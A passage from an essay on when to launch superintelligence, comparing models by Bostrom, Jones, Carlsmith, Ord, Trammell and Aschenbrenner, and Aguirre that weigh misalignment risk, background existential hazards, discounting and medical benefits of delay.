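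He thinks the view confuses age with what usually accompanies it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. People who find little value in being 90 today might feel differently if they and their friends were healthy. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to stay alive even in poor health. It is weaker evidence about centuries of more life, because the patients were asked about trading away months. Someone could want every remaining month at 85 and still think the thousandth year would be worth little.

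### Wealth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here come from the earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In his first model, each year that people run AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People choose how long to run it, and all the growth and danger arrive at once. Whether another year is worth the risk depends on how much they value being alive compared with being richer. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. People should keep running the AI until that ratio rises to ten, the growth rate divided by the risk.

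How soon it gets there depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists describe this with a risk-aversion parameter, also written γ but here applied to consumption instead of years of life. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing above a fixed limit, and they should run it for only 4.5 years, becoming 57 percent richer at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never turn it on in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations.

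His second model is closer to a launch decision. AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and society either adopts it or does without it forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk society should accept, depending on whether AI brings 10 percent growth or immediate unlimited wealth, and whether it also halves the death rate.

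| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk of extinction on its own. Halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 25 percent. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units" because both change people's chances of being alive, so the declining value of extra money does not affect the comparison.

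The 25 percent comes almost directly from his assumptions. He discounts the future at 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent death rate, so the value of future life shrinks by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth a third more, enough to offset a one-in-four chance of losing it. If AI instead reduced the death rate to the 0.07 percent that Bostrom expects, the same calculation would justify a risk of about 46 percent. Without the discounting, the justified risk would be 93 percent, close to Bostrom's limit.

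Jones counts people born later as well as those now alive, but discounts the later ones. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. If γ is 2 and wealth is unlimited, discounting much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent when AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent when AI also halves deaths. It rises in the second case because later generations would live longer too, and their gains would count almost fully.

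Jones's limits also concern whether to use AI at all, not when to use it. He notes that delay may be best as long as safety work can lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it no longer can. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the first model to include such a delay. He also let the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI, which makes AI less valuable. In the case most affected, this cut the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

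Houlden then considered a six-month pause before running an AI that would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. He assumed the pause would cut this risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases, the pause did more harm than good because people had to wait for the growth. The pause helped when extra wealth kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. In those cases people would run the AI for a long time, so a small fall in the yearly risk added up. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.3 percent in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4 percent in the unfavourable cases.

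When Houlden let people choose the length of the pause, he at first found a pause worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either extra wealth kept much of its value or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had made it settle on choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. His early results therefore give little reason to think that pauses are rarely justified. They also measure a different loss from Bostrom's, mostly economic growth rather than people's lives.

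### Objections to the person-affecting reckoning

Carlsmith doubts that these calculations describe what people want. If they did, he argues, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. A one-in-a-million risk of death shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about 21 minutes. If that person also has an even chance of living 1,400 years, the loss is about six hours, and many ordinary car journeys would no longer be worth the danger. Most people do not live this cautiously, and Carlsmith does not think they are clearly mistaken by their own standards.

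A defender of the calculation can reply that most people do not expect superintelligence to extend their lives, so their behaviour reflects their beliefs and not their values. This is fair for people who have never considered the possibility or who reject it, but less convincing for those who take it seriously and still do not reorganize their lives around it. Their choices suggest that they value distant centuries much less than a simple count of years implies, which would make longer delays acceptable.

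Another suggestion is cryonics, in which people who fear dying before a safe launch have their bodies frozen in the hope that future medicine will revive them. This would reduce the harm from delay if it worked, but Carlsmith thinks it would have to work very reliably to make much difference. Even a 50 percent chance of revival would at most halve the hazard, and only for people who were frozen. He puts the chance significantly lower, partly because providers such as Alcor have not, as he understands it, shown that their methods preserve the connections between brain cells. With Bostrom's hazard, a 10 percent chance of revival for everyone would lengthen the best delay in the running example only from 9.4 to 10.2 years.

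The moral objection is that a launch puts everyone at risk without their consent, including people who would have preferred to wait, whereas a heart patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In his model, a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 19 percent of people for certain. Almost everyone would find it monstrous for a government to kill that many people, about 1.5 billion, by lottery so that the rest could live for centuries.

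The two cases differ in ways that matter to many people. The lottery requires someone to kill on purpose, while people who launch superintelligence hope that nobody will die. The lottery also leaves some people with long lives and others with none. No launch date would have everyone's consent, and a pause lacks it too, since a cancer patient who might have lived after an early launch did not agree to wait.

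The lack of unanimous consent therefore cannot settle the launch date by itself. The date depends largely on whether exposing people to a new danger is worse than leaving them in an existing one. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should require a lower risk at launch than the formula gives. Someone who sees no difference can accept the formula, but still has to explain why a healthy 20-year-old should bear a risk for the benefit of people with less time left.

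People also care about more than their own survival. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. This argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it omits the wish to have children in the future and the hope that humanity will continue after one's own death. An early launch puts both at risk, whereas deaths from old age during a pause do not end humanity.

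A person-affecting calculation can include these wishes, since the people who have them are alive now. Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, and that this could justify lower limits on risk. If someone regards the end of humanity as an additional loss equal to everything they personally stand to gain from a successful launch, their launch threshold falls by half. In the running example, the best delay then rises from 9.4 to about 16 years with Bostrom's hazard, and from 15 to about 20 years with a death rate that starts at 0.75 percent and rises with age.

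## What delay costs or saves for humanity's future

On the impersonal view, a few years' delay matters very little in itself. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) reached this conclusion after showing how large the loss from delay can look. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. A civilization with advanced technology could use that energy to support huge numbers of people, so for every year before that happens, an enormous number of worthwhile lives are never lived.

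### Why a short delay costs the future so little

Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own and has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could sustain ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay. The loss is far larger if computers could run human minds. He assumed that machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² calculations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. On those figures, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second.

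A delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's value, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future would last a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that value, while an existential catastrophe would destroy all of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years, which is roughly the figure Bostrom gives. He concludes that anyone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

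The argument assumes that the value of separate lives adds up and that people in the distant future count almost as much as people now. Bostrom thinks it still holds if the future is discounted, but only at a very low rate. At 1 percent a year, the rate Jones used, an endless future of steady value is worth only 100 years of the present. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies about one year of delay instead of ten million.

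### Humanity's risk while it waits

A civilization that pauses AI can still destroy itself in a nuclear war or with an engineered pandemic, and it would then lose the same long future that misaligned AI threatens. Waiting longer may therefore not be worthwhile, even while research is still making AI safer. If that future is nearly all that matters, the best launch date is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

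Carlsmith compares how much each year of delay reduces misalignment risk with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a century without AI. The comparison assumes that humanity's main aim is to reach a flourishing future with superintelligence. He admits that this is a moral assumption, but he calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk.

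In the running example, misalignment risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If there is also a hazard of 0.1 percent that ends at launch, the best delay is about 38 years instead of nine. The table shows humanity's chances for several launch dates, calculated from the same model.

| Years until launch | Misalignment risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
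|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 17% | 82% |
| 20 | 6% | 92% |
| 38 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90% |

The first 20 years of waiting raise humanity's chances by 42 percentage points, and the next 18 years add only three. Any launch between about 25 and 60 years from now gives at least a 94 percent chance, so the exact date matters little.

Each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the absolute reduction shrinks over time. The risk falls by five percentage points in the first year, about two in the tenth, 0.7 in the twentieth and 0.1 in the thirty-eighth, when the gain no longer exceeds the hazard. Carlsmith thinks real progress could follow a similar pattern, with the risk falling by at least a point a year at first and then by more than 0.1 points a year for some time.

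The 38 years also depend on research keeping up its pace throughout, which is a demanding assumption. If research permanently stopped lowering the risk after ten years, people should launch then, at a risk of 17 percent, because waiting longer would only add danger.

Carlsmith's best guess is that an ideally coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years while learning how to make it safe. He is more confident of this if that world gives significant weight to future generations, as he thinks a wise and compassionate one would. His biggest doubt is that the world might become much more dangerous during the delay for reasons other than misaligned AI, and that safe superintelligence would have removed much of that danger. Even so, he guesses that the first, easiest gains from alignment research would justify the delay.

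He does not think this justifies waiting for near certainty. He says some advocates of restraint would keep a pause in place at a misalignment risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast the risk is still falling. In the running example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 1 percent.

### Where the 0.1 percent comes from

Carlsmith bases his figure on *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of the main dangers. MichaelA's post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses most of these figures.

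| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as permanent dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

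Excluding AI, these add up to about 9 percent. Carlsmith gives Ord's non-AI total as roughly 6 percent and rounds it up to 10. These figures all come to 0.1 percent a year or somewhat less. They are averages over a century in which biotechnology will keep advancing, so the hazard over the next few years may well be lower. Ord assumes that people will take the dangers seriously and respond to them. If they carried on as before, he would put the total risk about twice as high.

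The evidence is strongest for natural dangers, which contribute almost nothing to the total. Ord argues from how long humans and similar species have lasted in the fossil record that the extinction risk from natural causes is at most 0.1 percent a century. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites a lower estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, of less than one in 870,000 a year. If humanity faced only natural dangers, the best delay in the running example would be about a century.

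Nearly all of the 0.1 percent therefore comes from dangers that people create, and more than half of it from the two categories for unforeseen and other dangers. History provides little evidence about those. Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. But an error of that size would change the best delay by a much smaller factor. In the running example, the best delay falls from 38 years to 27 if the hazard is three times as high, and rises to 48 if it is a third as high.

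Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger on the list apart from AI, but the philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord has not justified his estimate for them. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, goes through Ord's argument step by step. Ord points out that biology is advancing quickly, and that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. He concludes from past accidents that even laboratories with the highest safety rating are not secure enough for the most dangerous pathogens. He adds that the Soviet Union once had 9,000 scientists working on biological weapons. He also argues that as the techniques spread, more people will be able to use them, perhaps including a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried to weaponize anthrax.

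Thorstad accepts most of these facts but does not think they come close to supporting a one-in-thirty chance of existential catastrophe. He quotes a weapons expert who says the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a battle. In a thousand-page report for the US government on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, the worst outcome modelled was 80 million deaths, about 1 percent of humanity. He also disputes Ord's claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. A reader of his post objected that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have evidence of this yet.

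Thorstad gives good reasons to distrust the one-in-thirty estimate, though he does not offer another number. If the total hazard were only 0.01 percent a year, the best delay in the running example would be 59 years. But he also argues in his series that leading estimates of AI risk are too high, including those in an earlier report by Carlsmith. Someone who agreed with him on both might divide both figures by ten, to a misalignment risk of 5 percent and a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. The best delay would again be about 38 years, but it would raise the chance of a good outcome from 95 to just over 99 percent, instead of from 50 to 95.

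### Would superintelligence end the danger?

These calculations assume that a successful launch removes the background hazard completely. Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could reduce it, for example by warning leaders about the consequences of major decisions, helping countries avoid war and countering new biological weapons. Carlsmith also thinks a large reduction is plausible, but he points out that superintelligence could create new threats.

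The "time of perils" hypothesis is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will become very low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner associate it with the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord. They also note Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted it without a strong defence.

If the hypothesis is false, humanity has a much shorter future to protect. A civilization that faces a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year lasts 1,000 years on average. Removing one percentage point of misalignment risk is then worth about ten years of delay rather than ten million. For the future to last a billion years on average, the hazard would have to fall to one in a billion a year.

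This creates a problem for people who think the danger is very high now and also think that preventing one catastrophe has astronomical value. If humanity faced a 20 percent risk of destruction every century, it would last about 450 years on average. Eliminating the risk for the present century would add only one century to that average. Preventing a catastrophe has astronomical value only if the danger later falls and stays low. Otherwise, the interests of people alive today are no longer negligible compared with those of future generations, and the case for delaying several decades is much weaker.

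The best launch date changes less. If a successful launch only halved the hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year, and life was otherwise no better than before, the best delay in the running example would rise from 38 to 44 years. If the launch did not lower the hazard at all, people who cared only about humanity's survival should never launch, since doing so would only add to the danger.

They might still want superintelligence for the better life it could bring. If each year after launch were worth ten years now, the best delay would be about 39 years even if the launch did not reduce the hazard, because with a longer wait humanity would be more likely to destroy itself before enjoying the improvement. Any large benefit that humanity could lose by waiting is a reason to limit the delay, and greater safety is only one such benefit.

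### Does faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

Some economists argue that slowing technology usually makes humanity less safe in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity has to pass through each level of technology, and faster progress shortens the time it spends at the dangerous ones.

Suppose humanity needs 50 years to get through a dangerous period, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and is safe afterward. Its chance of surviving is 61 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and the chance would rise to 78 percent. If technology never became safe, catastrophe would eventually be certain, so faster progress could not make it more likely. Catastrophe would also be certain if humanity stopped permanently at a dangerous level of technology.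 The paper's own example is a world that somehow went back to 1924. The risk may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This does not explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Aschenbrenner proposed an answer in a 2020 paper, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes. As people become richer, they may choose to spend much more on safety. Growth would then bring larger yearly risks at first but fewer risky years overall. Economists call this pattern, in which the danger rises and then falls, a Kuznets curve.

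The 2024 paper with Trammell gives a formula for the hazard:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people choose to have, and δ̄ is a constant. People lower x when they ban dangerous products or spend money on protection, such as systems for detecting pandemics. In the model, β must be greater than α, so that safety measures can outpace the dangers of new technology. When α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. But they could keep their consumption at the old level and spend the other half of their possible consumption on safety. That would multiply the hazard by 2 × ¼, leaving it at half its original level.

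Cutting some consumption hurts richer people less, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. In the model, this can lead them to spend so much on safety that humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely, even though every new technology is dangerous in itself.

*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports that Thorstad considers this economic argument the best one for the time-of-perils hypothesis. He objects that the 2020 version treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks more plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 formula, the hazard rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism.

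A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes another objection, by the researcher Carl Shulman. The model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world that best balances consumption against danger, but real governments do not decide like that. The response to Covid is some evidence for his point. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that many people in biosecurity expected a surge of spending on defences against future pandemics, followed by neglect. Instead, spending was disappointing in Britain from the start and even worse in the United States. The idealized conditions do not resolve Shulman's objection, because they assume good coordination on AI but leave other dangers at their real-world level.

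Even if the growth models are right, they do not count strongly against a temporary pause in AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly study what happens when all technology speeds up or slows down together. They acknowledge that people can often speed up or delay particular technologies, and that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering could lower pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. A pause on AI capabilities work that lets safety research continue would be similarly selective.

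In another example, faster progress is disastrous because safety improves with time regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard at time t is the level of technology, (1 + t)ᵏ, times a safety factor, (1 + t)⁻². A higher k means faster technological growth. If technology does not grow, k is 0 and humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. The chance falls to 14 percent if k is 0.5, and catastrophe is certain if k is 1 or more. A pause for alignment research resembles this example if researchers can make progress without building more dangerous systems.

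The risk from the launch itself also differs from the continuing hazard in the basic model. When the danger comes from trying a new technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has no effect if each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), they add that faster growth raises this risk if the danger grows more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Neither case includes the reason for pausing AI, which is that safety research could make a later experiment less dangerous.

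In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it has much less bearing on holding back one technology for ten years while the rest of the economy keeps growing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that, in a world close to transformative AI, favouring safer technologies over dangerous ones for several years could be quite valuable.

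### A hazard that rises during a pause

Bostrom thinks the background hazard is likely to increase while humanity waits, as powerful technologies other than AI appear. Carlsmith worries especially about biology, where AI could enable many more people to make dangerous pathogens and defences might not keep up. A perfect pause would stop developers from building more capable systems, but people could keep learning how to misuse existing ones.

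In his update to *The Precipice*, Ord finds that the main risks have moved in different directions. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, partly because the world is no longer heading for the highest emissions and partly because scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and he expects arsenals to grow. When he wrote the book, he knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing arsenals could cause human extinction, but larger arsenals might change that.

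Ord sees pandemic risk changing in both directions. Language models make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to create and spread new pathogens. He describes this as speeding up an existing trend, as biological techniques keep becoming easier for less skilled people to use. But several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, whereas vaccines had typically taken decades. He is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and machines that can identify any pathogen from its genetic material. Both could work against engineered diseases without requiring superintelligence.

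In a Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, experts estimated that AI capabilities would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Very few epidemics could threaten humanity's survival. But if the existential risk from engineered pandemics also rose fivefold from Ord's estimate, the total hazard would rise from 0.1 to about 0.24 percent a year, and the best delay in the running example would fall from 38 to 30 years.

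A much larger increase would change the answer more. The table shows results for several constant hazards, again assuming that misalignment risk falls by 10 percent a year and that the hazard ends at launch.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe over a century without a launch | Launch threshold | Best delay if misalignment risk starts at 50% | Chance of a good outcome with that delay | Best delay if misalignment risk starts at 5% |
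|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% | 16 years |
| 0.5% | 39% | 4.5% | 23 years | 85% | 11 months |
| 1% | 63% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% | none |
| 5% | 99% | 32% | 4 years | 55% | none |

When misalignment risk starts at 50 percent, the case for a long pause is strong even at a hazard of 1 percent a year. A five-year pause would be better than an immediate launch unless the hazard exceeded about 6.9 percent a year, nearly 70 times Carlsmith's figure. This supports his guess that the first gains from alignment research would outweigh the hazard even in a more dangerous world, as long as the starting risk is high and research makes steady progress.

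When misalignment risk starts at only 5 percent, how long humanity should wait depends largely on the size of the hazard. It should wait 16 years if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, less than a year if it is 0.5 percent, and not at all if it is 1 percent. People who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether to pause if they have different views on pandemics and war.

A gradually rising hazard shortens the best pause without making its early years less worthwhile. If the hazard climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1 percent over 20 years, the best delay is a little under 18 years. This is almost the same as for a constant hazard of 1 percent, because each further year of waiting is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the hazard at that time. But humanity's chance of a good outcome is 84 percent instead of 77 percent, because the early years are safer.

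People could also use the pause to reduce the hazard, for example with AI tools short of superintelligence, as Carlsmith suggests. In the running example, each halving of the hazard adds between six and seven years to the best delay.

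## Which benefits would have to wait

During a pause on superintelligence, people could still use many other kinds of AI to help cure diseases and raise living standards. They would lose only what Carlsmith calls the "unique benefits" of the systems they hold back. A benefit is separable if people can get it without building those systems, and inseparable otherwise. The more of the benefits are separable, the less people lose from a year of delay.

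Suppose existing tools have already suggested a drug for some disease, and testing and distributing it will take twelve years. A superintelligence launched in year five could only speed up the remaining seven years of that process, so postponing the launch would do little harm to the drug's future patients. But if only a superintelligence could design a treatment that reverses ageing, trials could not begin until after the launch, and each year of delay would postpone the treatment by a year.

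The launch model's single scale of "AI capability" does not capture this difference. Two systems that are equally useful to a medical researcher get the same score, even if one only predicts the shapes of molecules while the other makes plans and carries them out. If narrower or less autonomous systems can provide many of the same benefits with less danger, as Carlsmith suggests, people can steer AI development towards them as well as slow it down.

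### Aguirre's proposal to build tools instead

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes forgoing systems that combine autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks) at or above the level of the best human experts. He argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, and that it would let machines replace them entirely. He also thinks nobody could control a system that was more capable than its makers and acted on its own.

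Aguirre would have developers build "tool AI" instead. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is very capable but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. An "oracle" that only answers questions could be both general and highly capable, as long as it stayed passive. Aguirre accepts that systems with two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) would need careful management, and that a tool can be dangerous, as a chainsaw is. People could also combine several limited systems into a more powerful one and still understand how it works.

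Legal liability would enforce much of the line. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak (roughly, below expert level at its task), narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. Governments would also cap computing power. The initial limit on training would be 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023. No developer had trained a system above that limit when he wrote in March 2025.

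Aguirre expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research, better education and help in settling disputes. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that language models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody built a larger one. But a growth forecast is little help in estimating how soon anyone could cure ageing.

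Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases and achieving immortality would take longer with tools alone, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because medical advances would be of little use if AI led to war or social collapse. He adds that if some benefits require superintelligence, people can wait until it is safe, and that almost everyone will still enjoy them. This last claim is roughly true for a short wait, but about half of the people now alive would die during a 40-year wait, assuming a death rate that rises with age.

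### Whether the three properties come apart

Carlsmith guesses that the trade-offs in Aguirre's proposal "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, though he doesn't estimate how much harder. Aguirre's own notes give some reasons to agree. Aguirre says that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. If an oracle can answer questions about what to do next, someone can write a program that carries out each answer and then queries it again. Aguirre suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about actions. Either would also be less useful for work that requires planning, such as running a long series of experiments.

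A tool that has to work without supervision may need more generality than its task appears to require. Driving, for example, looks like a narrow task, and Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can do it reasonably well. But driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world.

A system can also be a tool in Aguirre's sense and still endanger many people. He thinks an expert system for virology should probably face stricter rules than its narrowness and passivity alone would imply. It would be unlikely to escape human control, but it could help someone make a pathogen. A pause that allowed such tools because they posed little misalignment risk would still leave people exposed to misuse, and might increase the background hazard while they waited.

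Attempts to sort technologies in advance into dangerous and protective ones have a poor record. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, examines the idea that humanity should slow the first kind and speed up the second. He points out that a missile shield looks defensive but might encourage the country that has it to strike first. When Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could reduce other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today.

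He concludes that people should keep reviewing such judgements and seek independent opinions. He also allows that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials. Many medical tools may be equally clear. The difficult cases are likely to be tools for designing biological molecules or planning research, where abilities that help a doctor may also help an attacker.

### What tools could do for medicine

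The best example of a separable benefit is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre says it used only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. It shows that an AI system can far outperform people at an important scientific task without being general or autonomous. But a protein's shape is only one of the things a researcher needs to know to make a drug, and the drug still has to work safely in patients. AlphaFold's problem was also clearly defined, and Aguirre observes that AI can usually learn a task when people can state the goal or measure success precisely. Reversing ageing is much less well defined, so AlphaFold's success is only weak evidence that tools could manage it.

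Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes the optimistic case for much more powerful AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that compresses the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He recognizes that experiments and clinical trials take time, but expects trials to go faster when drugs work better. Aguirre objects that the world doesn't need a server farm full of digital geniuses, because tools could help the millions of talented people it already has.

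The two positions differ mainly on how much faster research would go. If superintelligence made biology ten times as fast, as Amodei's forecast implies, a century's worth of progress would take ten years after an immediate launch. If people paused for ten years while biology continued at its present speed, they would complete ten years' worth of that progress during the pause and the other 90 in the nine years after it. The work would finish nine years later than without the pause. If tools tripled the speed of research during the pause, it would finish seven years later, and if they made research five times as fast, five years later.

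Patients would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if things other than intelligence also slow medicine, such as the clinical trials that Bostrom points to. If trials and factories limited even a superintelligence to three times the present speed, and researchers with good tools could reach the same speed, patients would lose nothing by waiting. They would lose much more if a superintelligence could predict a drug's effects well enough to make most trials unnecessary. Amodei's forecast is therefore a strong reason to hurry only if superintelligence could overcome obstacles that would still hold back researchers with good tools.

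### Longer lives before launch

If tools did reduce the death rate, people would have less to fear from a long pause. The table applies the launch formula to the running example, starting from Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 percent and assuming tools reduce it immediately. The last column gives the highest risk at which launching now is still better than never launching.

| Fall in the yearly risk of death due to tools | Average years left without superintelligence | Launch threshold | Best delay | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never |
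|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 19% | 9.4 years | 97% |
| 25% | 53 | 15% | 11.7 years | 96% |
| 50% | 80 | 10% | 15.3 years | 94% |
| 75% | 160 | 5% | 21.9 years | 89% |
| 90% | 400 | 1.7% | 32.3 years | 71% |

Reducing the death rate by a quarter would be an extraordinary medical achievement, but it would add little more than two years to the best delay. The best delay becomes much longer if tools prevent most deaths, which would almost certainly require treatments for ageing itself. If tools reduced the death rate by 97 percent, to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, extending life would no longer be a reason to launch.

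Bostrom points out that people could have reason to wait even before any such treatment arrived. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence, they might prefer to launch in 50 years, when the systems would be much safer. If the death rate fell by the same proportion, five years at today's rate and 45 years at a tenth of it would carry the same risk of death as 9.5 years at today's rate. If today's rate is 2.5 percent a year, about 21 percent of people would die during the 50 years, instead of 71 percent.

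In a borderline case, where misalignment risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay rises from eight months to about 24 years if people know that a treatment will cut the death rate by 90 percent in five years. But the longer wait increases life expectancy by only about 5 percent, from roughly 1,120 years to 1,180.

In practice, nobody would be certain that the treatment was coming. Suppose that people in the same borderline case would find out in year five whether it worked. By the same arithmetic, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above about 31 percent. Bostrom does not estimate this chance, though he considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. His main tables assume that none occurs, so someone who thinks that ordinary medicine or AI tools have a good chance of slowing ageing soon should favour a longer wait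 than the tables imply.

Bostrom also calculates the effect when safety research makes its largest gains at the start of a pause. The next table gives his results for a world where superintelligence is ready now. Safety progress is very fast for about four months, fairly fast for another year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. People in this world think life after launch would be twice as good as life now, and they discount future years at the rates shown.

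| Misalignment risk at the start | Death rate unchanged, 3% discounting | Death rate falls to the post-launch level, 3% discounting | Death rate falls to the post-launch level, 1.5% discounting | Death rate doubles, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
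| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years | 5.6 years |

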